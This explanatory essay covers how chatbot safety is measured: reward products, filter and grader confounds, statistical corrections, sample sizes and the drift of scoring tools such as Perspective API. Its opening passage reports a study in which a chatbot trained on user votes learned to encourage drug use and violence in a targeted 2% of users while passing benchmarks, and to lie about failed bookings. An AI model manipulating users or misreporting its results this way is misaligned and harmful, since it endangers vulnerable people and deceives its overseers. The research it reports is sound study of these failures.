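In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) investigated more harmful ways for a chatbot to win approval than saying goodbye too often. To avoid hurting anyone, they had other language models play the users, and repeatedly trained a small Llama model on their votes. In one setting, users who felt tempted by drugs or violence voted for replies that encouraged them, and the chatbot soon learned to encourage them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.

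The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users in the first setting reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Training favoured this behaviour because the 2% voted for harmful replies and the other 98% voted for good ones, so a model that could tell the groups apart got votes from both. Ordinary tests are poorly suited to finding this behaviour, and the model's scores on public benchmarks for toxicity and sycophancy were no different from those before training.

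Adding standard safety examples to the training data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, though, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started talking users out of making them, which was harder to detect.

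Williams and colleagues built the vulnerable users' bad judgement into the simulation, so their results show what training on these users' votes can do, but not how common such votes are. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence from real people. They used a classifier to find conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for example by confirming a persecution story or scripting every message to a romantic partner. Severe cases of even the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among more than 500,000 interactions that users rated, those with moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

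Approval was well below average for conversations with signs that someone had already acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. But approval was above average for conversations with signs that someone had adopted a false belief. People apparently marked down harm only once they had noticed it. The comparison is limited because each vote applied to a whole conversation, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The results still suggest that collecting more votes, or removing trolls, won't make votes a reliable guide to this kind of safety.

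### Judging the answer instead of the refusal

OpenAI's newer safety training addresses a problem that BlenderBot's canned responses ran into, which is that a safe refusal can be useless. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the older approach as teaching a model to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. This made the outcome depend heavily on wording. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic material when the question sounded like an engineering problem, but refused when it was reworded to sound slightly more suspicious.

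Safe-completion training scores the model's answer. One reward model rates its safety from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more serious violations, and another rates its helpfulness on the same scale. The reward is the product:

reward = helpfulness × safety

An answer can count as helpful if it does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal and offers a good alternative. Suppose a user asks how car thieves work. The table gives invented scores for three answers and compares the product with a weighted average that gives helpfulness 80% of the weight.

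| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| General overview of common methods | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

Training on the average of the helpfulness and safety scores would favour the dangerous answer. Multiplying the scores prevents this, because an answer with a safety score of zero gets zero overall, however helpful it is. The bare refusal also scores low.

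Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matching models, one with each approach, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. An automatic grader rated the safe-completion model safer on requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful, especially on malicious requests, where its average score was more than one point higher on a four-point scale. Part of that difference comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

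The human evaluation is more persuasive because the reviewers used their own judgement without seeing OpenAI's rules. On 2,000 prompts, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time, and the rest were ties. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer answers that they considered clearly unsafe. Since the two models differed only in their safety training, this is much better evidence for the method than OpenAI's comparison of GPT-5 with o3, two models that differed in many other ways.

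The gain in safety was modest, and the method depends on a safety score that detects the harm. A reply that flatters a user or encourages a delusion may break no rule in the safety policy. It then gets the full safety score, and its reward depends entirely on how helpful it seems.

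## Separating the effect of a better model from that of a better classifier

After retraining both the filter and the chatbot, Meta put BlenderBot 3x on its public website and compared it with the old model. Users marked 0.15% of the old model's replies as inappropriate and 0.07% of the new one's. Both models ran behind the retrained filter, so the comparison can show only the effect of changing the model with the new filter already in place.

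Xu and colleagues inferred, but did not measure, that the improvement over the original release must have been larger, since that release also had the weaker filter. This assumes that the new filter works better in live use, and their main evidence for that is an F1 comparison with an unfair baseline. The old model's record doesn't support the assumption either. Users flagged about 0.10% of its replies when it ran behind the old filter and 0.15% when it ran behind the new one. This probably doesn't mean the new filter made things worse, since the users may have changed in the meantime and the 0.15% comes from very few flags.

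The live test covered 957 conversations. If each had about 12 bot replies, as in the earlier data, and Meta divided the conversations evenly between the two models, each model gave about 5,800 replies. Users would then have flagged roughly nine of the old model's replies and four of the new one's. Even if the two models were equally likely to draw a flag, 13 flags would split at least this unevenly about 27% of the time, so chance could easily explain the difference. The true counts may be even smaller, since the new model's published percentages also fit two flags in about 2,700 replies.

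The test was large enough to measure more common reactions. Thumbs-up votes rose from 2.12% of replies to 3.47%, or from about 120 votes to about 200 on the same assumptions. That increase is unlikely to be chance unless a few enthusiasts cast many of the votes. Users probably liked the new model better, but that is poor evidence that it was safer.

### Two models and two filters

To separate the two changes, engineers have to test each model with each filter. In an invented example, 2% of the old model's drafts are unsafe and 1% of the new one's. The old filter catches half of the unsafe drafts and the new filter catches 90%. The share of unsafe replies that reach users is:

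unsafe replies reaching users = unsafe drafts × (1 − filter's recall)

| | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| New model | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The whole update cuts the rate from 1.0% to 0.1%. The new model accounts for 0.5 percentage points of that fall if the company changes the model first, but only 0.1 if it changes the filter first. Ratios don't depend on the order, because the new model halves the rate with either filter and the new filter divides it by five with either model.

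The ratios hold only if each filter catches the same share of both models' unsafe drafts. Retraining may remove a model's crude insults but leave disguised ones that are harder to recognise. If the new filter catches only 80% of the new model's unsafe drafts, the bottom-right figure becomes 0.2%, the same as for the old model with that filter. A company that compared the models only behind the new filter, as Meta did, would then see no improvement, even though the new model drafts half as many unsafe replies.

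Which comparison to make depends on what the company wants to know. The results below include the subtler failures.

| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new model draft fewer unsafe replies? | Both models' drafts before filtering | 2% against 1% |
| How much does the new filter help the old model? | The old model behind each filter | 1.0% against 0.2% |
| With the new filter in place, does changing the model protect users better? | Both models behind the new filter | 0.2% against 0.2% |
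| How much safer is the service than before? | The old model and filter against the new pair | 1.0% against 0.2% |

Engineers can test the four combinations of old and new models and filters at a lower cost than four separate experiments by giving both models the same messages, saving the drafts and running both filters over them. People then have to judge only two sets of drafts. Engineers should also count the harmless drafts that each filter blocks. To measure how a canned response changes the rest of a conversation, which saved drafts can't show, the company has to assign live users to the four combinations at random.

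Subtler failures are a particular risk when engineers train a model against its own filter. Ball and Haupt (2025), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training a model to avoid being blocked pushes its drafts towards the filter's threshold, where the filter makes more mistakes. BlenderBot 3x may have had this problem, because Meta used the same retrained safety classifier to help label the model's training data and then to screen its replies.

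Ball and Haupt's remedy rewards the model for drafts that score far from the threshold in either direction. The filter's score runs from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe, with the threshold at 0.5:

reward = usefulness + |filter's score − 0.5|

The second term rewards a clearly unsafe draft as much as a clearly safe one, because the filter can easily block the unsafe one. This training could therefore make the whole system safer without making the model's own drafts safer, and a test of the model alone would miss the benefit. Ball and Haupt tested four models together with a filter, and the average harmfulness score fell for all of them, in one case from 0.19 to 0.04. Their main comparison was with the same models before this training, not with models trained to avoid blocking, so the results are better evidence for the remedy than for the problem.

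Counting what a filter blocks can overstate its contribution. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested a language model with and without Jev, a filter that can check both requests and replies. Without Jev, the model answered 349 of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, and refused the other 171. With Jev checking only the requests, the model answered two. Jev blocked 517 requests, but the number answered fell by only 347, because the model would have refused most of the others anyway.

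On a set of harmless requests, the Jev filter blocked 24 and the model refused three more. The paper attributes most of these refusals to the filter, which is probably right. But the 24 blocked requests never reached the model, and only a run without the filter can show how many it would have answered.

### How the grader changes the measured rate

The example so far assumes that someone knows which replies are unsafe. In practice, a company often relies on an imperfect automatic grader. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, write the rate it reports as:

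measured rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

The first term counts the unsafe replies that the grader catches, and the second counts the safe ones that it wrongly flags. Suppose that 0.2% of the replies reaching users are unsafe, and the company replaces a grader that has 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate with one that has 90% and 0.5%. For 100,000 replies, the results are:

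| | Old grader | New grader |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies caught, out of 200 | 160 | 180 |
| Safe replies wrongly flagged, out of 99,800 | 998 | 499 |
| Measured rate | 1.16% | 0.68% |

The measured rate of unsafe replies falls by 41%, although the replies are the same. The new grader catches more of the unsafe replies, but it raises so few false alarms compared with the old one that the total still drops. A company that changes graders therefore has to re-score its old replies with the new grader before comparing them with new ones.

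A real improvement, by contrast, can be almost invisible. When the grader stays the same, the formula gives:

change in measured rate = (recall − false positive rate) × change in prevalence

With the old grader, halving the true rate from 0.2% to 0.1% lowers the measured rate by only 0.079 percentage points, from 1.16% to 1.08%. Switching graders changed the measured rate by six times as much.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the grader with the largest gap between recall and false positive rate, called Youden's *J*. Unlike F1, *J* doesn't depend on how common unsafe replies are in the test set. The researchers simulated 100,000 choices among three graders. In 75% of them, choosing by balanced accuracy, which ranks graders in the same order as *J*, picked the grader that ranked the models best. Choosing by F1 did so in 62%.

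But between 1% and 50% of the replies in those simulations were bad. When failures are rarer, *J* gives too little weight to false positives. In one of Collot and colleagues' real examples, grader A had 76% recall and a 15% false positive rate, while grader B had 57% and 8%. A has the higher *J*, at 0.61 to B's 0.49. Yet if only 0.2% of replies were unsafe, detecting the same change would take about a tenth fewer replies with B, because fewer false alarms would obscure it.

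### Correcting the measured rate

If a company knows its grader's error rates, it can rearrange the formula to estimate the true prevalence. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests:

estimated prevalence = (measured rate − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

For the old grader, this gives (1.158% − 1%) ÷ (80% − 1%), or 0.2%. The new grader's result also comes to 0.2%, so the calculation correctly removes the apparent improvement.

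*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that the correction fails if a grader is as likely to flag safe replies as unsafe ones, because the formula then divides by zero. When failures are rare, the correction is unreliable even for much better graders. Most of the replies the old grader flags are false alarms, so a small error in the assumed false positive rate can be larger than the prevalence the company wants to estimate. If the company believes the false positive rate is 1% but it is really 1.2%, the corrected prevalence comes out at 0.45%, more than double the true value. If the false positive rate is really 0.8%, the result is −0.05%, which is impossible.

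Negative rates do occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For one collection of films, one of the grader's error rates was estimated from only three human-labelled examples, and the correction turned three of the four results negative.

In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) estimate the grader's error rates from a sample that people have also labelled, and calculate a confidence interval that allows for the uncertainty in those labels. This correction has the greatest advantage over counting the human labels alone when about half the answers are good. In a search for rare failures, nearly all the answers are good. On answers from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies, none of the seven graders they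 tested was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels alone.

Another method, prediction-powered inference, starts with a random sample of the replies that people have read. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, describe a general version:

estimate = human rate in the sample + *w* × (grader's rate on the other replies − grader's rate in the sample)

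The basic method sets the weight *w* to 1. Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, this method is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. An improved version uses the weight that gives the least uncertainty. If the weight is zero, the grader has no effect on the estimate.

The table shows these methods applied to the old grader and the same 100,000 replies, of which 0.2% are unsafe. People read about 5,000 replies in each case. The margins are approximate 95% margins of error.

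| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±0.36 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight of 1 | ±0.29 |
| Human labels alone | ±0.12 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight (about 0.13) | ±0.12 |
| People read every flagged reply and a random sample of the rest | ±0.06 |

Two of the corrections are much worse than ignoring the grader, and the best-weighted one is barely better. The grader is far more useful for deciding which replies people should read. People who read all 1,158 flagged replies would find 160 of the 200 unsafe ones and could use their remaining time to estimate how many the grader missed. A more accurate grader would make the corrections more competitive, especially if it raised fewer false alarms.

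Comparing two models is harder, because the grader may make different mistakes on each. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works when the labelled sample has a different share of bad answers from the new data, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same. A company that labels the old model's replies once can therefore reuse those labels for a later model only if the grader's error rates are the same on both models' replies.

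Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut on two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, but an automatic grader placed it 12.7 points behind because the grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Correcting both models with the same error rates widened the error, placing Gemma 33 points behind with a confidence interval that excluded a tie. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly placed Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points, roughly three times the true figure.

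A safety grader could fail in the same way. If a new chatbot's plainer style lowered the old grader's false positive rate from 1% to 0.9%, the measured rate of unsafe replies would fall by 0.1 percentage points, more than if the number of unsafe replies had halved. Fiedler recommends measuring the grader's error rates separately for each model, publishing them with their uncertainty, and making a weaker claim if the rates differ noticeably. This requires more human labels, but reusing the old ones assumes that the models fail in similar ways, which is risky when engineers have just retrained one of them to change how it fails.

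### How many replies a comparison needs

Even with perfect grading, a small test can easily miss a real improvement. The number of replies needed from each model is roughly:

replies per model ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' true rates of unsafe replies. The constant 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a 5% chance of reporting one when the models are equally safe. When unsafe replies are rare and the new model halves their rate, the formula simplifies to about 47 ÷ *p*₁.

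| Fall in the true rate | Replies needed from each model |
|---|---|
| 1% to 0.5% | 4,700 |
| 0.2% to 0.1% | 23,500 |
| 0.1% to 0.05% | 47,000 |
| 0.01% to 0.005% | 470,000 |

The first row is close to the 4,670 that Kaur (2026) calculates for the same case in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Confirming a fall from 0.15% to 0.07% in the live BlenderBot test would have required about 27,000 replies from each model, nearly five times as many as the test probably had.

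An imperfect grader greatly increases the number of replies needed. With the old grader from the example, detecting a fall from 0.2% to 0.1% would take about 280,000 replies per model, compared with 23,500 for a perfect grader. Automatic grading is cheap enough to make a sample of that size possible, but a larger sample can't correct the comparison if the grader's error rates differ between the two models.

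These numbers also assume that each reply is independent of the others. Replies from one conversation tend to be good or bad together, so they carry less information than the same number from separate conversations. Kaur gives the standard adjustment:

effective number = number of replies ÷ [1 + (replies per group − 1) × correlation]

If each conversation has 12 replies and the correlation between replies in the same conversation is 0.1, the effective sample size is the number of replies divided by 2.1. The 5,800 replies from each BlenderBot model would then give about as much information as 2,800 independent replies.

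Public test sets are usually far too small for this kind of comparison. Kaur estimates that AdvBench, which has 520 requests, has about a 23% chance of detecting a fall in the unsafe-reply rate from 1% to 0.5%. None of the eight test sets she examined has an 80% chance. These test sets are more useful for putting an upper limit on one model's unsafe-reply rate. If a model produces no unsafe replies in *n* independent attempts, its true rate on that kind of request is probably below 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. A model that gives no unsafe replies on AdvBench therefore probably has a rate below about 0.6%, but ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 replies, all of them safe.

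Testing on harder conversations reduces the number of replies needed to detect a difference between models, because these conversations provoke more failures. Graders flagged 27.8% of the unfiltered BlenderBot 3's replies in its most hostile test conversations, and about 130 replies per model would be enough to detect a halving of that rate. But the result would apply only to similar conversations. Kaur found that requests in two common adversarial test sets resembled one another at least three times as closely as they resembled real users' messages, so improvement on them may not carry over to ordinary use.

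For the rarest failures, engineers can sample the same message many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some messages produced a harmful reply only after 10,000 attempts or more. To avoid generating so many, it uses importance sampling, which draws replies from a second model that misbehaves more often and gives each harmful reply a weight:

weight = chatbot's probability of writing the reply ÷ second model's probability of writing it

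If the second model gives a harmful reply 10% of the time and those replies have an average weight of 0.001, the chatbot's estimated rate is 0.01%. This estimate can show whether retraining made a rare harmful draft rarer, before any filter acts on it. But it depends on a grader to recognise the harm, and it applies to one message at a time. To turn it into a rate for the service, a company also has to know how often users send such messages.

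## What happens to old results when the scoring tool changes

A company knows when it changes its own grader, but researchers who use a grader run by someone else may not notice when it changes. This problem affected research on toxic language models for years because much of it relied on Perspective API, the public scoring tool also used to test BlenderBot 3 and the Cringe loss.

### How one tool became the standard

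Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective in 2017 to help websites moderate readers' comments. The user sends a short text and gets back a number from 0 to 1. At first Perspective rated only whether a comment was "toxic", according to Fortune (2017). Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. It later added scores for insults, threats, profanity and other faults.

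*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that a toxicity score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all texts are. A score of 0.8 doesn't mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the text is more hurtful than one with a score of 0.6. Researchers often count anything above 0.5 as toxic.

Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw told Tech Brew (2023) that the Perspective team had been thinking about people talking to each other, and that developers of generative models took up the tool later. It suited them because it was free and fast, covered 18 languages and came with more documentation than most commercial tools. In 2020 it supplied the scores for RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences cut in two. A language model completes the first half of each sentence, and Perspective scores the completion. HELM,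 a public benchmark that ranks language models, includes the same test. As more papers reported Perspective scores, anyone who wanted to compare a new result with an old one had to use Perspective too.

Those comparisons were fair only if the tool stayed the same. Jigsaw retrained it repeatedly, which was sensible because slurs and coded language change. But it gave users no version numbers or access to older versions, and warned them that it could not announce every update.

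### The same texts, scored again

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect by rescoring old texts with Perspective. RealToxicityPrompts was built with 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, but by February 2023 the same sentences were no longer evenly spread across the quarters.

| | Published in 2020 | Re-scored in February 2023 |
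|---|---|---|
| Prompts scored as toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity of the prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Whole sentences scoring below 0.25 | about 25,000 | 48,600 |
| Whole sentences scoring 0.75 or more | about 25,000 | 5,228 |

The number of toxic prompts fell by 46%, although Pozzobon and colleagues report 49%. Roughly 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed in the opposite direction.

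Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for the opening "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, and the score for "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" dropped from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores rose for several prompts with unusual compound swear words. These are the most extreme examples and may not be typical, but they suggest that the newer tool was more accurate. Even so, its scores can't be compared with the old ones.

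HELM scored each model's completions when the model joined the benchmark and kept the result, so models that joined at different times could have scores from different versions of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the completions of all 37 models in April 2023, less than six months after HELM's launch. On HELM's main toxicity measure, the share of completions classed as toxic, 13 models' results changed and 24 models changed rank. The share for OpenAI's text-curie-001 fell from 10.7% to 9.0%, and the model moved from 35th place to 23rd.

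More models changed rank than changed score, because a model that improves pushes others down. Microsoft's TNLGv2 7B, for example, stayed at 9.6% but dropped two places. The changes in rank also make the disruption look larger than it was, since the models from 27th to 32nd place were only about a tenth of a percentage point apart. The least toxic models hardly moved. A reader choosing between a model at the top of the table and one at the bottom would have made the same choice with either set of scores, but a reader choosing between neighbours in the lower half might not have.

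### Why the error favours new work

Researchers who develop methods for making language models less toxic usually compare them with earlier methods. Rerunning every earlier method is slow, so some researchers copy the published scores. If the scoring tool has since started giving lower toxicity scores to the same text, the comparison favors the new method.

In an invented example, a method scored 40% for toxicity when it was published in 2021, and a new method scores 32% today. A paper that copies the old figure would report an improvement of eight percentage points. But if today's scoring tool gives the old method's output 28%, the new method is four points worse.

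Pozzobon and colleagues found a real case in UDDIA, a technique that steers a model away from toxic words as it writes. The UDDIA paper took its figures for earlier methods from a 2021 paper. The measure was expected maximum toxicity, which is the worst score among a model's 25 completions of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. UDDIA's published result was 33.2%. Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the same text only months after a conference had accepted the UDDIA paper and got 23.6%. They found no announcement from Jigsaw that would explain so large a drop. The earlier methods' scores fell too, and when every method was scored with the same version of the tool, UDDIA compared less well with the others than the UDDIA paper had reported.

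Comparing new scores with old ones favors newer methods because Perspective became more lenient. If it had become stricter, newer methods would look worse than they are. Researchers would probably catch that error more often, because people tend to check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones.

### Re-scoring only the outputs

Re-scoring the completions but not the prompts creates another error. Researchers normally report results separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, since a model is more likely to produce toxic text after a toxic prompt. If they sort the prompts by their 2020 scores and grade the completions with a current tool, they apply two definitions of toxicity in the same table.

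Suppose the old tool labeled 1,000 of a test's prompts toxic and the other 3,500 harmless. The current tool labels 500 of those toxic prompts harmless. The model gives a toxic completion to 50% of the prompts that both tools label toxic, 10% of those whose label changed and 5% of those that both tools label harmless.

| | Prompts sorted by old scores | Prompts sorted by current scores |
|---|---|---|
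| Toxic completions after toxic prompts | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 250 of 500 (50%) |
| Toxic completions after harmless prompts | 175 of 3,500 (5%) | 225 of 4,000 (5.6%) |
| Toxic completions overall | 475 of 4,500 (10.6%) | 475 of 4,500 (10.6%) |

Both groups of prompts look safer with the old sorting, even though the completions and their scores are identical. The prompts that changed category were the mildest in the toxic group, so including them there lowered its rate. They are still worse than most of the harmless prompts, so moving them raises the harmless group's rate as well. Pozzobon and colleagues found the same pattern in five real models. Re-scoring only the completions made the models look less toxic, and re-scoring the prompts as well raised the rates again, especially for toxic prompts.

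The same mistake is possible with BlenderBot 3's conversations, which are divided into standard and adversarial. Anyone who grades them again with a newer classifier should also use that classifier to redo the division.

### The end of Perspective API

Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites advances in AI and falling demand for a separate tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another tool. As recently as January 2026, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) used Perspective to compare seven language models.

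Hartmann and colleagues examined how far research had come to depend on Perspective and found 241 papers that used or studied it. Of these, 83 compared other classifiers with it, 61 used it to grade language models, 50 used it to study online discussion and 29 used it to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques.

The survey describes several faults besides the silent updates. Perspective scores a text without the conversation around it. It also reads only the first 501 characters, so a long chatbot reply that turned abusive after that point could count as harmless. One abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. On tweets from members of the US Congress, no threshold gave an F1 above 33% for detecting incivility, though incivility is not the same as toxicity.

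Some developers used Perspective both to remove toxic text from a model's training data and to grade the finished model. The tool wrongly flags African-American English and harmless mentions of gay people more often than other text. The filtered training data therefore contains less of this language, and the same tool then gives the model a good score for avoiding it. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and closed competitors may be worse.

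After the shutdown, nobody will be able to check an old Perspective score or produce a new one. To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues scored 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets between May and August 2026 and published the results. Perspective's version isn't disclosed, so each score is labeled only with the time of the query. Researchers can run a new grader on the same texts and see where it differs from Perspective as it was in mid-2026. The archive can't reproduce scores from the 2020 or 2022 versions used for many published results, and it won't help score next year's chatbots.

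A change in the scoring tool does less damage to a study whose texts survive. Meta released the public's conversations with BlenderBot 3, so researchers can rescore them with another tool and compare them with newer conversations. If a paper published only its average Perspective score, researchers have no texts to rescore.

Hartmann and colleagues propose ten requirements for a replacement.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
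|---|---|
| Reproducibility | A citable version behind every score |
| Validity | A clear statement of what the tool measures and where it stops being suitable |
| Context | Information about who is speaking, to whom, and what came before |
| Uncertainty | Scores that reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Separate tests and results for each language |
| Independence | No control by a single company, and no grading of models trained on the tool's own labels |
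| Transparency | Open weights, training data and annotation rules |
| Legitimacy | A definition of toxicity written with the communities it affects |
| Accountability | Continuous outside audits and published corrections |
| Sustainability | Money from several institutions |

The first requirement would have prevented most of the confusion that Pozzobon and colleagues found, and it takes little work. Hartmann and colleagues point to a widely used open-source program for testing language models, whose contributors raise a test's version number whenever a change breaks comparison with earlier results. Other requirements conflict, since judging a reply in context means keeping more personal data about the people in the conversation. Nobody has built such a tool, so the proposal is untested, and Hartmann and colleagues did not estimate its cost.

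Detoxify, the open classifier used to score the WildChat logs, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects how toxicity was labeled there. OpenAI offers its moderation tool under a name ending in "latest", and the model can change while the name stays the same.

### Whether language models make steadier graders

Many developers now ask a general-purpose language model to grade replies. Such a model can read a whole conversation and apply written rules, which addresses two of Perspective's weaknesses, but scores can still change from one version to the next.

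In *MUSE* (2026), two OpenAI models graded the same 190 chatbot turns with the same instructions. GPT-4o labelled 12.1% of them as complying with a harmful request, and GPT-5.2 labelled 4.7%. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o labelled the turn as complying and GPT-5.2 did not. A company that graded last year's chatbot with GPT-4o and this year's with GPT-5.2 could therefore report a 61% improvement even if the replies were identical.

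A newer grader can be more lenient or stricter than the one it replaces. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of several models score the same research proposals. The newer version of Qwen was more lenient, while GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4. The updated Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote a different and relevant explanation for each. Its average score also changed, but correcting for that would not have helped, because the scores no longer separated good proposals from bad ones. The quality of a proposal is more open to dispute than whether a reply contains a slur, so safety grades may shift less, but the *MUSE* result suggests that they can still shift a great deal.

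A model can also change while its name stays the same. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked chatbots to copy out a fixed set of Wikipedia articles. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from about 20% to 60%, with no announcement from OpenAI. Each topic had only about ten articles, so this was perhaps four more refusals. A grader built on GPT-4.1 could change in the same way, though the study did not use the model as a grader. OpenAI's moderation tool stayed constant between public updates, so a hosted grader can be stable if its owner keeps it unchanged.

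Random variation seems to be a smaller problem, at least for averages. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a language model graded the same replies for safety three times and gave nearly the same average each time. Individual verdicts are less reliable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a grader judged which of two answers was better, and 21.2% of its verdicts changed when it ran again. The overall result moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points, compared with up to four points when a different model did the grading. The two models being compared were almost equally good, which makes changed verdicts more likely.

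Graders that each give steady results may still disagree about what is safe. For the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six language models judge the safety of the same replies. When the replies concerned advice on subjects such as finance, or automated decisions about people, the models' verdicts in English matched 74% of the time. But graders that call nearly everything safe will often match by chance. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the models scored −0.04 on these replies and 0.60 on those about violence and similar subjects.

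Scoring answers with a panel of several models may not settle what counts as unsafe advice. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that even when the models agree, they may share a bias, such as a preference for fluent answers over accurate ones. People therefore still have to check a sample of the panel's scores.

The problem extends to language that communities use in their own way, such as slurs reclaimed by the group they target. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) used these slurs to test possible replacements for Perspective, and found that both specialised moderation models and general ones had low agreement with human judgements. Giving the models definitions improved some verdicts and worsened others. The human annotators also found these cases difficult, so no grader could have agreed with every annotator.

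### Keeping scores comparable

The most useful precaution is to save the outputs with the prompts or conversations that produced them. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish these with the scores and the date of scoring, and to treat old results as outdated if the outputs aren't available. If a language model does the scoring, the record should also include its exact version, instructions and settings. Zhang and Yang found that just rewording the instructions partly restored the spread of Mistral's scores.

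With the old outputs saved, a developer can split a reported change into two parts:

reported change = (new replies − old replies, both by the new grader) + (new grader − old grader, both on the old replies)

Suppose the old grader marked 1.2% of last year's replies as unsafe, and the new grader marks 0.7% of this year's. If the new grader marks 0.8% of last year's replies as unsafe, then 0.4 percentage points of the 0.5-point fall come from the change of grader and 0.1 from the change in replies.

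Re-scoring everything after each update can be expensive, and the tool's owner may not announce the update. A control set, which is a fixed collection of texts that the tool scores again at regular intervals, helps with both problems. Pozzobon and colleagues suggest that benchmarks such as HELM re-score a control set whenever they add a model. If the control scores have changed, the organisers should re-score all earlier models and remove or mark any that they can't re-score.

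*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turns this idea into a continuous alarm. People label the control texts once, and the current grader keeps scoring them while it also monitors the live product. A decline in the product doesn't change the control scores, but a change in the grader can shift both sets of scores. In all 60 test runs that replaced one Gemini model with another, the alarm correctly identified the grader as the cause. A common alternative repeats an ordinary significance test after every new score, which increases the risk of a false alarm. It raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often it checks.

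Li's tests measured general quality, where most scores are informative. Measuring rare safety failures requires a much larger control set. If a grader's false positive rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, it will flag about one of 200 harmless texts instead of two, a difference nobody would notice. Yet in the earlier example, a switch of graders that included this fall cut the measured rate of unsafe replies by 41%. The control set should contain thousands of harmless replies, which are inexpensive to score with a grader, and enough unsafe ones to show whether recall has changed.

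Small control sets can also understate a change that they do detect. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 disagreed about whether a proposal met a pass mark for 12.5% of Zhang and Yang's 48 control proposals, but for 33% of a larger set. Zhang and Yang recommend adjusting the scores only if the new grader still ranks the items in much the same order. If the order has changed, developers should re-score the old items or keep the old grader. They shouldn't use a new grader that gives almost everything the same score.

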